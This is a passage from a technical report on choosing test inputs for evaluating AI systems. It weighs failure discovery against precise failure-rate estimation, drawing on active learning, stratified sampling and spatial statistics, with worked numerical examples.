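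With a fixed kernel, σ depends on which inputs the evaluator has tested, not on the results. An evaluator who always tests the most uncertain input will therefore spread the tests out regardless of where they find failures.

### Drawing the boundary of a failure region

Suppose a company wants to pass every request with at least a 20% chance of failure to a human. It needs the boundary of the set of inputs where f(x) ≥ θ, with the threshold θ at 20%. Finding this boundary is called *level-set estimation*. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed choosing the input with the highest *straddle* score:

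straddle(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|.

The score is high when the prediction is both uncertain and close to the threshold. It is positive when the threshold lies inside the 95% interval around the prediction. A score like this, used to pick the next test, is called an *acquisition function*. The table compares four of them on four invented requests, for a surrogate that predicts failure probabilities directly.

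| Request | Predicted failure probability | Standard deviation (points) | Straddle score | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | −60.2 | Highest predicted failure |
| B | 25% | 10 | 14.6 | Straddle |
| C | 20% | 2 | 3.9 | Most doubtful side of the threshold |
| D | 50% | 20 | 9.2 | Highest uncertainty |

Testing request A would probably find another failure, but A is already clearly inside the region. Request C is exactly on the boundary, but the surrogate already estimates its probability so precisely that another test would change little. The estimate for request D is very uncertain, though D is probably inside the region.

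Bryan and colleagues compared such rules on a simulated function of two variables with a winding, broken boundary. They counted how many tests each rule needed to put 99% of points on the correct side. The straddle rule took 106 tests, choosing the most uncertain point took 207, and random choice took 617. Choosing the point whose side was most in doubt had not succeeded after 10,000 tests, because it kept choosing points along a stretch of boundary it had already found. The straddle rule has the milder weakness that it can run too many tests at the edges of the input space, where uncertainty is high because points have neighbours on only one side.

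*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) turned this approach into an algorithm with a guarantee on the number of tests it needs. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each input and classifies the input as inside or outside the region once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. It next tests the most ambiguous unclassified input.

Pass/fail results make the boundary of a failure region harder to find. An input just inside a 20% failure-rate boundary fails almost as often as one just outside, so a single result there is weak evidence of which side the input is on. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022), which deals with yes/no outcomes, warns that trying to reduce uncertainty everywhere can waste tests far from the threshold.

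A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also blurs abrupt changes. If a system works perfectly up to some limit and then always fails, the Gaussian process predicts a gradual change and may put the boundary in the wrong place. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) therefore train a classifier to predict only which side of the boundary an input is on, and space the next tests out along the estimated boundary. On their simulated examples, this usually took fewer tests than the alternatives. They assume the same input always gives the same output, so the method would need changes for a language model whose answers to the same input vary.

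### Finding failure patterns in unlabelled data

In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) tried to find groups of similar errors in image classifiers at the lowest labelling cost. As in active testing, running the system was cheap but labels were expensive.

Nguyen and Nguyen define a failure pattern with a graph. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. They then remove the correctly classified images, and any connected group of at least M errors is a pattern. They set M to 10 and varied k from 7 to 24. An error outside such a group counts as noise, however serious it is.

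A Gaussian process then estimates how likely each unlabelled image is to belong to a pattern that the search has not yet confirmed. Its kernel compares both the images and the labels that the classifier gave them. An error raises the estimate for similar images, and a correct answer lowers it. Once the search has confirmed a pattern, the method treats that pattern's images as correct answers, which directs the search towards other patterns.

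The images go to the annotators in batches of 25. Picking the 25 with the highest estimates could produce 25 near-copies, so Nguyen and Nguyen use a *determinantal point process*, a probability model that favours varied sets. It scores a batch by the determinant of a matrix

L = ϑS + (1 − ϑ)P,

where S holds the similarities between images and P has the estimated failure probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight ϑ runs from 0, which only confirms suspected patterns, to 1, which only seeks variety.

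For two images with similarity s, the determinant of S is 1 − s², so it is near zero for near-copies and 1 for unrelated images. Take two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 and failure probabilities of 80%, and two unrelated images with failure probabilities of 60%. With ϑ at 0, the near-copies win by 0.64 to 0.36. With ϑ at one half, the unrelated pair wins by 0.64 to 0.58. (This leaves out an adjustment to S for images that already have labels.)

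Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on 15 datasets of about 6,000 images each. The table gives the average share of patterns found.

| How the next images were chosen | 10% of images labelled | 20% of images labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1% | 6% |
| Confirmation only (ϑ = 0) | 24% | 33% |
| ϑ = 0.25 | 17% | 28% |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 17% | 31% |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 14% | 24% |
| Variety only (ϑ = 1) | 0% | 7% |

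Confirmation was clearly useful, although even the best setting missed two thirds of the patterns. The differences between the middle settings were small compared with the variation across datasets. In the five datasets with the most pattern errors relative to other errors, an even mix found 52% of the patterns after 20% of the images were labelled, while confirmation alone found 38%. On one dataset, confirmation alone found many errors but few patterns, while the mixed settings found every pattern after about 40% of the images were labelled.

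The comparison puts random choice at a disadvantage because a search gets credit for a pattern only after labelling at least ten connected errors in it. If a pattern has 30 images and the evaluator labels a random tenth of the file, the evaluator labels about three of the 30 and gets no credit, despite having seen the problem about three times.

### Work since 2023

Evaluators of language models can write new inputs instead of picking them from a file. In *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes test questions for another. At each step it writes either a question on a new topic or a variant of an earlier question. The search chooses which question to build on by scoring each one on the share of its past variants that the tested model failed, plus a bonus if the question has rarely been explored.

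For Llama 3.1 8B, the search by Huang and colleagues found 19 clusters of failures, while the model's failures on existing benchmarks formed 4. Both sets contain about 240 failures (the number of clusters times their average size), so the search found narrower clusters rather than more clustered failures. The method itself may explain some of this, since writing variants of one question naturally produces a tight cluster. But when they clustered equal numbers of failures from both sources together, few clusters contained failures from both, which suggests that the search found weaknesses the benchmarks had missed.

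*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) applied a similar idea to assistants that answer questions about meetings. It used earlier results to plan new questions and found 2.5 times as many failures per test as random probing did. *ProEval* (2026) both finds failures and estimates performance.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with errors the evaluator already has and ask a person whether particular examples belong to the same group, or *slice*. They tested this on online comments in a toxicity dataset, using groups that people had defined in advance. Asking about the examples the classifier was least sure of worked best. For comments that readers disagreed with, 250 answers out of a possible 12,504 gave 85.8% accuracy in classifying membership. Groups with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments that mention Christians, needed only a few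 hundred answers, but accuracy for some groups defined by readers' reactions had hardly improved after 1,000. The method helps to mark out a group that someone has already noticed, more than to discover a new kind of failure.

### Scores for discovery, and how they mislead

*Recall* is the share of all existing failures that a search finds. Measuring it requires a complete count of the failures, which is available in experiments on labelled data but seldom in a real evaluation. Recall also depends on the number of tests. When Garnett and colleagues searched a set of research papers, their best method had a recall of only 8.5%, but 500 tests could have found at most 23% of the targets.

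*Failures per test* is easy to compute, but a method can score well on it by repeating the same kind of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for generating sensor errors that make a simulated lunar lander miss its landing pad. With adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to cause likely failures, 91% of the generated tests failed. With the paper's own method, based on the kind of model that generates images, 67% failed.

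Delecki and colleagues also compared the generated tests with 1,000 known failures. They drew a neighbourhood around each known failure that extended to its fifth-nearest known failure. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated test. The new method covered 88% of them. Adaptive stress testing covered 3%, so although it found more failures per test, those failures were nearly identical. *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods a generated test falls into, divided by five. It can exceed 1, and a search can score well on it by staying where known failures are most crowded.

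Coverage also has two problems: it can take a lot of computation to measure, and it can hide rare kinds of failure. To collect the 1,000 known failures of the lander, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion random simulations, which would have taken 520 days on a single processor core. Someone who can run that many simulations has little need for a special search method. And because the known failures come from random sampling, most of them are of common kinds. If one kind accounts for 1% of failures, a search can miss it and still reach 99% coverage.

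Counting the kinds of failure avoids this, since a rare kind counts as much as a common one, but the count depends on how the evaluator groups the failures. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), which covers searching for examples of a rare category, uses class coverage as its main score. This score is meant to reflect both whether a search finds such examples and how varied they are. Simpler diversity scores, such as the average distance between failures, rise with any strange input, including one the evaluator has mislabeled.

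### How the similarity measure defines a region

A failure region is a set of similar inputs, so changing the measure of similarity changes the regions. In Nguyen and Nguyen's graph, no errors are connected if k is zero, and all of them form a single pattern if k is large enough. If M is 1, every error is a pattern. The user chooses both k and M. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's average error to exceed that of the whole dataset by some margin, and the slice to be as coherent as possible. The margin is easy to check, but coherence also depends on a measure of similarity.

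Clusters of failures in embedding space often lack a clear common theme, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes in its study of image generators. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also points out that the number of clusters strongly affects the quality of the slices, and that the scores needed to choose that number require the true slice labels, which nobody has in practice.

A poor measure can also make the search miss a region. In the juggling problem from Kim and colleagues, most of the failures came from a single fraction, 2/7. If the kernel compares fractions by size, 2/7 is very close to 3/10, and a few successes at 3/10 would lower the predicted risk at 2/7. The search might then never test 2/7.

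Huang and colleagues found that embeddings of the question alone tend to group failures by topic, which mixes different mistakes together. They add a description of the error before computing the embedding, so that the groups reflect how the model fails. This helps a developer who wants to fix a particular kind of mistake. But the description exists only after a failure, so evaluators can't use it to choose among untested inputs. Successes have no error description, so evaluators also can't calculate a failure rate for these groups. To do that, they have to define each group by features of the input and count the successes that share those features.

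## When do the two aims agree, and when do they compete for the same tests?

Up to a point, testing risky inputs more heavily finds more failures and makes the estimate of the failure rate more precise. Beyond that point, it still finds more failures but makes the estimate less precise.

### Five ways to spend 1,000 tests

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator can run 1,000 tests on a support assistant and divides incoming requests into three strata: routine (A), complicated (B), and a rare, troublesome kind (C).

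| Stratum | Share of inputs, W | Failure rate, p | Share of all failures | W²σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 32% | 0.00403 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 32% | 0.000385 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 36% | 0.000025 |

The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.4%. A simple random sample has a standard error of √(0.014 × 0.986 / 1,000), or 0.37 percentage points, and finds 14 failures on average. For a stratified sample with a tests on A, b on B and c on C,

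variance = 0.00403/a + 0.000385/b + 0.000025/c, and

expected failures = 0.005a + 0.05b + 0.5c.

Neyman allocation gives each stratum tests in proportion to its share times its standard deviation. These products are 0.0635 for A, 0.0196 for B and 0.0050 for C. They add up to 0.0881, so A gets 72% of the tests, B 22% and C 6%. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is 0.0881/√1,000, or 0.28 percentage points.

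| Design | Tests on A / B / C | Standard error (points) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.37 | 14 |
| Proportional allocation | 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.34 | 14 |
| Neyman allocation | 720 / 223 / 57 | 0.28 | 43 |
| Equal thirds | 333 / 333 / 333 | 0.36 | 185 |
| Mostly C | 100 / 100 / 800 | 0.66 | 406 |

Moving from simple random sampling to Neyman allocation cuts the standard error by a quarter and triples the number of failures found. Moving from Neyman allocation to equal thirds finds four times as many failures, but the standard error rises again. Whether the aims compete therefore depends on the starting point. An evaluator who samples at random could switch to equal thirds and improve both results, but one who already uses Neyman allocation can find more failures only by giving up precision.

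The last design finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate. On average it finds only half a failure in A, although A produces about a third of all failures in use. In 61% of such samples, A shows no failures, and the estimated overall rate is then around 0.95%. A single failure in A would raise it to about 1.85%. A accounts for 91% of the estimate's variance, so the 800 tests on C add almost no precision.

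They may not help a developer much either. Neyman allocation already finds about 28 failures in C and 11 in B. The last design finds 400 in C but only 5 in B, so if the failures in C share one cause, the developer learns less from it than from Neyman allocation.

### Why the aims agree at first

When a stratum's failure rate p is small, the standard deviation σ of its results is roughly √p, so strata that fail more often also have more variable results, and extra tests there serve both aims. Running fewer tests on inputs that never fail also serves both aims. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's airline-booking trials, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed. Cycling evenly through all the scenarios used 34% of a 50-trial budget on those 24, while the failure-seeking search used 2.8%.

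Above a failure rate of 50%, σ falls as p rises. If C failed 95% of the time, Neyman allocation would give it 26 tests instead of 57. If C always failed, a single test would be enough to measure its failure rate, but someone collecting failures would want to run every test in C.

Differences in cost can also make the two aims favor different samples. Suppose a test on C needs an expert and costs four times as much as the others. The classical rule for unequal costs, which *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applies to model evaluation, divides each stratum's Neyman weight by the square root of its cost per test. With money for 1,000 ordinary tests, the rule would give C 27 tests. But C would still yield two and a half times as many failures per dollar as B, so a tester looking for failures would keep testing C.

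Experiments with real classifiers fit this picture fairly well. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight designs with 200 tests each. One was importance sampling, which selected images with probability proportional to the classifier's lack of confidence. On handwritten digits, where the classifiers failed on 5% to 10% of images, this design found 70 failures on average, against 15 for simple random sampling, and the precision of the estimates did not differ significantly. On CIFAR-100, where the classifiers failed on 34% to 43% of images, it found 144 failures against 78, but its estimate was significantly worse.

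The result on digits is about what theory predicts, since sampling in proportion to the true failure probability is exactly as precise as simple random sampling. In the three-stratum example, sampling this way puts roughly 321 tests on A, 321 on B and 357 on C, with a standard error of 0.37 points and 196 expected failures. If the guide to where failures occur is accurate, the test finds the extra failures without losing precision.

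Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) show how much depends on that proviso in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested 17 models that classify computer code, again with 200 tests per sample. The table shows results for one unequal-probability design, guided by how unusual each input is for the model compared with its training examples. The figures are medians, and the error is the typical distance between the estimated and true accuracy.

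| Task | Error, random sample (points) | Error, guided sample (points) | Failures, random sample | Failures, guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate code | 2.5 | 1.9 | 41 | 58 |
| Predicting technical debt | 3.4 | 9.3 | 80 | 115 |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 3.4 | 11.5 | 77 | 82 |

On duplicate code, the guided sample was better for both aims. On vulnerabilities, it more than tripled the estimate's error and found hardly any more failures. The models for the last two tasks failed on 25% to 58% of inputs, a range in which σ barely changes, so even a perfect guide could have improved the estimate only a little.

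In the same study, the designs that specialized in one aim differed more from one another. The two with the most precise estimates found about as many failures as simple random sampling did. The two that found the most failures typically had two to five times the estimation error of simple random sampling.

### The trade-off curve

The five designs in the example are only a few of the possible splits. For any target number of failures, some split has the lowest standard error. Plotting that error against the number of failures gives the *trade-off curve*, also called a Pareto frontier. No split on the curve can be changed to improve one result without worsening the other.

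The argument behind Neyman allocation also gives the curve. An extra test in stratum h now has a second benefit besides lowering the variance: it finds pₕ failures on average. If the evaluator gives every failure the same fixed value, the combined benefit must be equal in all strata at the best split, which gives

nₕ ∝ Wₕσₕ / √(1 − v pₕ),

where v expresses how much a failure is worth compared with precision. At v = 0 this is Neyman allocation. In the example, C takes nearly all the tests as v approaches 2.

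| Expected failures | Best split, A / B / C | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 720 / 223 / 57 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 625 / 202 / 173 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 468 / 152 / 380 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 312 / 101 / 587 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 156 / 51 / 793 | 0.58 |

The curve is nearly flat at first. Going from 43 failures to 100 makes the failure-rate estimate about 0.01 points less precise, while going from 300 to 400 makes it 0.17 points less precise. Evaluators who want both results should rarely stop exactly at Neyman allocation, because they can find more failures with little loss of precision.

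A split of 492/159/349 finds as many failures as equal thirds (185) but lowers the standard error from 0.36 to 0.33 points. The design with 800 tests on C can also be improved, since a split of 147/48/805 finds as many failures with a lower standard error of 0.60 points.

### Three ways to choose a point

**A weighted sum.** The evaluator gives discovery a weight w and precision a weight 1 − w, and chooses the split with the best total. Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017), in *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this for experiments that should both benefit their participants and measure every option. Their score is

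w × (average reward) − (1 − w) × (average error × √n).

The factor √n offsets the decrease in error as the sample grows, so a given weight has the same effect at any budget. In the example, when the reward is the number of failures and the error is that of the overall rate, weights of 0.09, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.48 produce the splits with 100, 200, 300 and 400 failures.

These weights are hard to choose by intuition, and they don't carry over from one problem to another. Erraqabi and colleagues used data from a mathematics game with 64 versions, where the reward was how long players kept playing. A weight of 0.6 on reward gave almost the same result as assigning players evenly. At 0.95, the average reward rose from 91.7% to 94.2% of the best version's, and the average error of the 64 estimates rose by 14%. A method that optimized only for reward reached 97.1% and nearly doubled the error.

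With a **precision floor**, the evaluator fixes the largest acceptable standard error and finds as many failures as possible within it. Erraqabi and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to a weighted sum, because each floor corresponds to some weight. But a floor is much easier to justify, because the evaluator can derive it directly from the decision that the failure rate has to support. For example, simple random sampling has a standard error of 0.37 points and finds 14 failures. If the evaluator would accept that error, a split of 379/123/498 has the same standard error and finds 257 failures.

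With a **fixed random share**, the evaluator reserves part of the budget for a simple random sample, estimates the failure rate from that sample alone, and uses the rest to search for failures. In the example, 500 random tests and 500 tests on C also find 257 failures, but the standard error is 0.53 percentage points. Pooling all the results by stratum reduces it to about 0.42, provided the tests on C are a random sample of C.

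This is less efficient than the best split, but the estimate from the random share needs no strata, weights or guesses about where failures are. The search can follow any method, including a person's hunches, without affecting the estimate. This approach also works if the evaluator is badly wrong about the risks, which isn't guaranteed with either of the other two methods.

Tax authorities have the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unreported, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used audit data from 2006 to 2014 to simulate whether one sample of 600 audits a year could do both. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of the true average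 adjustment.

| Design | Tax recovered | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 14.7% |
| A tenth random, the rest on the highest predicted amounts | $41.3 million | 37.4% |
| Known probabilities that rise with the predicted amount | $40.5 million | 24.5% |

The second design estimates the average from its fixed random tenth alone. The third gives every return a known chance of selection, so a weighted estimate can use all 600 audits and still be unbiased. The third design recovered about the same amount as the second, and its estimate had a standard deviation a third smaller. The best split has the same advantage over the fixed random share in the three-stratum example, but here the data are real and a model's predictions replace the known risks.

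### Learning the failure rates from a pilot

All these calculations use the true failure rate of every stratum, which the evaluator doesn't know. The usual solution is to run a *pilot*, a small first sample from each stratum, and use the results to allocate the remaining tests.

Small pilots are risky because strata that seldom fail often show no failures in a few tests. Suppose the evaluator first runs ten tests in each stratum in the example. There is a 57% chance that all the tests in A and B pass. If they do, the estimated standard deviations for A and B are zero, and Neyman allocation assigns the remaining 970 tests to C. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of about 0.5%, with a computed standard error of 0.02 percentage points, when the true rate is 1.4%.

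The same pilot is good enough for finding failures. Ten tests of C will show at least two failures 99% of the time, so C stands out. But precision depends mostly on A, and ten tests provide very little information about a failure rate of 0.5%. An evaluator who trusts a small pilot will therefore tend to end up with a failure-seeking sample unintentionally.

A simple remedy is to add half a failure and half a success to each stratum's pilot results, so that no estimated standard deviation can be zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this after a pilot of ten tests per stratum. If the pilot finds no failures in A or B and five in C, the final split in the example is about 871/96/33. The standard error would be 0.31 points if that split were fixed in advance, which is lower than with proportional allocation and close to the lowest possible.

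Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that the problem remains however large the main sample is. In experiments with two groups, normally distributed results and a pilot of 20, Neyman allocation is less precise than an even split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. The danger is greater for results with high *kurtosis*, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. For pass/fail results it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or 198 in stratum A, so rare failures are an especially bad case.

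To decide how far a pilot should change the design, Yamin (2026) proposes in *When and How to Pilot* that the evaluator compute a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, σ, and, when there are two groups, put the midpoints into the Neyman formula. For example, after 33 tests on A without a failure, the 95% interval for A's failure rate runs from 0 to about 9%. The interval for σ then runs from 0 to 0.29, with a midpoint of 0.14. That is twice the true value, so A gets too many tests instead of too few.

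Yamin simulated pilots of 30 in designs based on four field experiments. Trusting the pilot completely produced an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine cases, because some pilots left a group with no further observations. The cautious rule never did noticeably worse than ignoring the pilot. Yamin suggests using about n^(2/3) of n observations for the pilot, or 100 out of 1,000. That figure comes from a worst-case analysis of two groups, so it is only a rough guide for an evaluation with many strata.

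An older rule, which *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces to Sukhatme and Tang in 1975, uses the pilot only to choose between proportional and Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) instead keeps revising the estimates, using Thompson sampling, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used to search for failures. It randomly draws a variance for each stratum and runs the next test in the stratum where the drawn variances imply the largest gain in precision. On a dataset of online comments, its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than that of equal allocation, while methods that treated estimates from a sparse pilot as accurate could do more than ten times worse.

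Setting a minimum number of tests per stratum also helps, but the minimum should grow with the stratum's size. Erraqabi and colleagues require at least about √n tests on each option, or 32 in the example. With only 32 tests on A, the standard error of the overall rate would be at least 1.1 points. Allocating half the budget in proportion to size, the safeguard described earlier for importance sampling, works better here because it keeps the standard error at or below 0.47 points.

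## Why can a sample that is good for estimation be bad for prediction?

When an evaluator divides inputs into strata, a failure in one stratum doesn't change the estimate for any other. A surrogate, however, uses each result to predict the results on similar inputs, so it needs a value for how quickly similarity fades with distance, which is the width h in the Gaussian process kernel described earlier. The evaluator rarely knows h and has to estimate it from the same tests used to make the predictions.

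Spatial statisticians have the same problem when they map pollution or disease from a limited number of measurements. They have found that the best measurement locations for learning the similarity model can be among the worst for predicting the map. In their literature, "estimation" usually means estimating the similarity model's parameters, such as h, rather than a failure rate.

### Four measurements on a grid

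Zimmerman (2006), in *Optimal network design for spatial prediction, covariance parameter estimation, and empirical prediction*, worked through a case small enough to check every design. A researcher can measure four of the 25 sites on a 5 by 5 grid. There are 12,650 ways to choose them, but many are rotations or mirror images of one another, which leaves 2,012 distinct designs. Two sites at distance d have a correlation of ρᵈ, so ρ is the correlation between neighbours. Each design gets two scores, and lower is better for both:

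- **Prediction:** treat ρ as known, calculate the variance of the prediction error at every site, and take the largest.
- **Estimation:** calculate how precisely the four measurements would determine ρ and the overall variance of the values. The score is the determinant of the approximate covariance matrix of these two estimates. Its square root is proportional to the area of their joint confidence region.

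The best designs for prediction spread the four sites out, because a measurement reveals little about distant places.

The best designs for estimation put the sites close together. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether ρ is 0.4 or 0.6. The correlation between neighbours is then either 0.4 or 0.6, which is a clear difference. The correlation between sites four steps apart is either 0.03 or 0.13, so their measurements look almost unrelated either way. When ρ is 0.5 and the overall variance is known, a pair of neighbours provides about nine times as much statistical information about ρ as a pair four steps apart.

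At a neighbour correlation of 0.5, the best design for prediction is the 14th worst of the 2,012 for estimation, and the best design for estimation is the 15th worst for prediction. Across all the designs, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.74. The conflict is stronger at lower neighbour correlations and disappears at about 0.8 or higher.

The exact ranks may be unreliable, because the estimation score relies on large-sample theory and four measurements are a very small sample. When Zimmerman simulated 102 of the designs, the rank correlation between this score and the actual estimation error was only 0.37 to 0.50. But the design with the best score came first or second in every simulation, so the advantage of clusters looks real.

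### A criterion for predicting with an estimated model

In practice, the researcher wants good predictions but doesn't know ρ. Zimmerman therefore uses a hybrid criterion, which adds the uncertainty about the similarity model to the usual prediction variance. If ρ is the only unknown parameter, the total at site s is about

σ²(s) + D(s) × Var(ρ̂),

where σ²(s) is the prediction variance with ρ known, ρ̂ is the estimate of ρ, and D(s) is the average squared change in the prediction per unit change in ρ. (With several parameters, matrices take the place of D(s) and the variance of ρ̂.) A design's score is the largest total at any site.

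The table shows how closely the three rankings of the 2,012 designs agree when measurements have no noise. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Neighbour correlation ρ | Hybrid and estimation | Hybrid and prediction | Prediction and estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.81 |
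| 0.5 | −0.52 | 0.73 | −0.74 |
| 0.7 | −0.17 | 0.98 | −0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The hybrid criterion favours clusters when neighbours are weakly correlated and spread-out sites when they are strongly correlated. This is probably because no design predicts unmeasured sites well under weak correlation, so the designs differ mainly in how well they estimate ρ.

Noise changes this. When half the variance was noise, the hybrid ranking stayed close to the estimation ranking at every value of ρ, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. With noisy data, the researcher needs measurements close together to separate the noise from real differences between places. This matters for AI evaluation because a single pass or fail is a very noisy measurement of a failure probability.

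With 50 measurements on a 100 by 100 grid, the hybrid designs were less extreme. They covered the whole area, like the best designs for prediction, but included a few small clusters.

Zimmerman also applied the criteria to a real network that measured acid rain in 19 cities in the eastern United States, with 11 candidates for a twentieth site. When average acidity was assumed to follow a curved trend across the region, the prediction and hybrid criteria both selected Charlottesville, Virginia. The estimation criterion selected Charleston, West Virginia, which added the most short distances between sites. When the average was assumed to be constant, all three criteria selected Minneapolis. The aims therefore don't always conflict, and the choice of site can depend as much on the assumed trend as on the aim.

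The conflict also tends to fade as the sample grows. In *Efficient Prediction Designs for Random Fields*, Müller, Pronzato and colleagues (2013) started with seven evenly spread points in a square and added more one at a time. Under the hybrid criterion, the first three added points served partly to improve the similarity model, and later points began to fill the gaps. After ten additions, choosing between the hybrid criterion and prediction variance alone made little difference. But Müller and colleagues note that the problem can be more serious in higher dimensions. Text embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, so the conflict may still matter in an evaluation with hundreds of tests.

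### Adding close pairs to a spread-out sample

Finding the best hybrid design takes a lot of computation. Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues, in *Inhibitory geostatistical designs for spatial prediction taking account of uncertain covariance structure*, propose a simpler recipe:

1. Draw most of the sites at random, but redraw any site that is closer than a minimum distance to another.
2. Pick some of these sites at random.
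3. Give each of the picked sites a partner at a random position close to it.

In simulations with 150 sites, the close pairs barely helped when the measurements had little noise. With more noise, they improved the predictions, and the best designs used 10% to 30% of the sample for close pairs. In a smaller comparison with 35 sites, this recipe predicted about as well as the best hybrid designs. Each hybrid design took at least eight hours to compute, while the recipe took less than half an hour.

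Chipeta and colleagues used it to plan a malaria survey in Malawi. They selected 176 of 857 households, all at least 123 metres apart, then added 24 more households, each within 80 metres of one already selected.

A sample without close pairs of sites can give a poor estimate of noise. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, describe two surveys of lead in moss in Galicia, Spain. The 2000 survey used 132 sites in a nearly regular grid, and the 1997 survey used 63 irregularly spaced sites, some of them close together. The larger survey gave an estimated noise variance of about zero, but its grid provided little information about noise. The smaller survey allowed a better estimate.

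A simple random sample contains some close pairs by chance. *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (Zhang, Cole and Gramacy, 2018) compared random samples with designs that make the smallest distance between points as large as possible. In two to five dimensions, the random samples estimated the kernel width more accurately. In six dimensions, the spread-out designs did better, partly because pushing points into the corners produces more varied distances when there are more dimensions. The advantage of random samples may therefore not extend to text embeddings, which have many more dimensions.

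Samples with no inputs close together tend to make the estimated width too large. The surrogate then generalizes a success to inputs that are not similar enough, and it underestimates the uncertainty in regions without tests. If the evaluator uses this uncertainty to choose the next test, those regions may stay untested and the error may never be found. Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor first estimate of the width can lead to tests that reinforce it.

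### Surveys that look for disease hotspots

Adaptive surveys use the results so far to decide where to measure next. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues, 2015) simulated surveys that could measure 100 of 4,096 sites. Measuring 30 spread-out sites first and then always adding the site with the most uncertain prediction gave an average prediction variance of 0.24, compared with 0.33 when all 100 sites were chosen in advance. Adding the most uncertain site improves coverage of the whole map and does not favour places with high values. The first sample still has to be large enough to fit the similarity model, since that model determines which predictions look uncertain.

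Health officials often need to know which places have a disease rate above a treatment threshold. *Finding hotspots* (Andrade-Pacheco, Rerolle and colleagues, 2020) simulated surveys to find such places, using data on two parasitic diseases from Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi, Haiti and the Philippines. Each survey began with 100 random sites. The adaptive version then added the site where a model's prediction of whether the rate was above the threshold was most uncertain.

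With 7 to 36 sites added this way, the model classified the remaining sites as accurately as it did with 100 random ones added. Bryan and colleagues found that nearly the same rule got stuck sampling one stretch of the boundary. The rule may have done better here because the model already had a rough map from the initial 100 random sites.

But after both versions had added 100 sites, the adaptive one had larger errors in the predicted disease rates in every country except Malawi. Overall accuracy can also hide missed hotspots. In Haiti, 31 adaptive sites matched the accuracy of 100 random ones, at about 82%, but identified only 35% of the hotspots, while the random sites identified 43%.

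Kabaghe, Chipeta and colleagues (2017) believe they were the first to use an adaptive design to map a disease in a human population (*Adaptive geostatistical sampling enables efficient identification of malaria hotspots*). Over a year in Malawi, they visited 1,377 households in five rounds, tested 876 young children, and mapped several areas with predicted malaria rates above 30%. They did not run a random survey for comparison, so the study shows that the method is practical but not how much effort it saves.

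### Preferential sampling

Regulators often put pollution monitors where they expect high readings, to catch violations, as *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) points out. If an analyst treats these sites as an ordinary sample, the predictions for other places will be too high. Statisticians call sampling *preferential* when the choice of sites depends on the values the analyst wants to predict, in a way the model doesn't account for.

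Diggle and colleagues simulated the effect with 100 measurements and predicted the value at a point near the centre of the map. In the preferential sample, a site was about 7.4 times as likely to be selected as one where the true value was one unit lower. They also tried samples with the same clustering but with sites chosen independently of the values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the prediction errors.

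| Sample | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Clustered, unrelated to the values | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Clustered where values are high | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

Clustering alone made the predictions less precise but did not bias them. The bias came from favoring sites with high values. Far from any measurement, a prediction relies mainly on the estimated overall average, which is too high in a preferential sample. The sample also distorts the similarity model, because its mostly high values differ less from one another than values from the whole map would.

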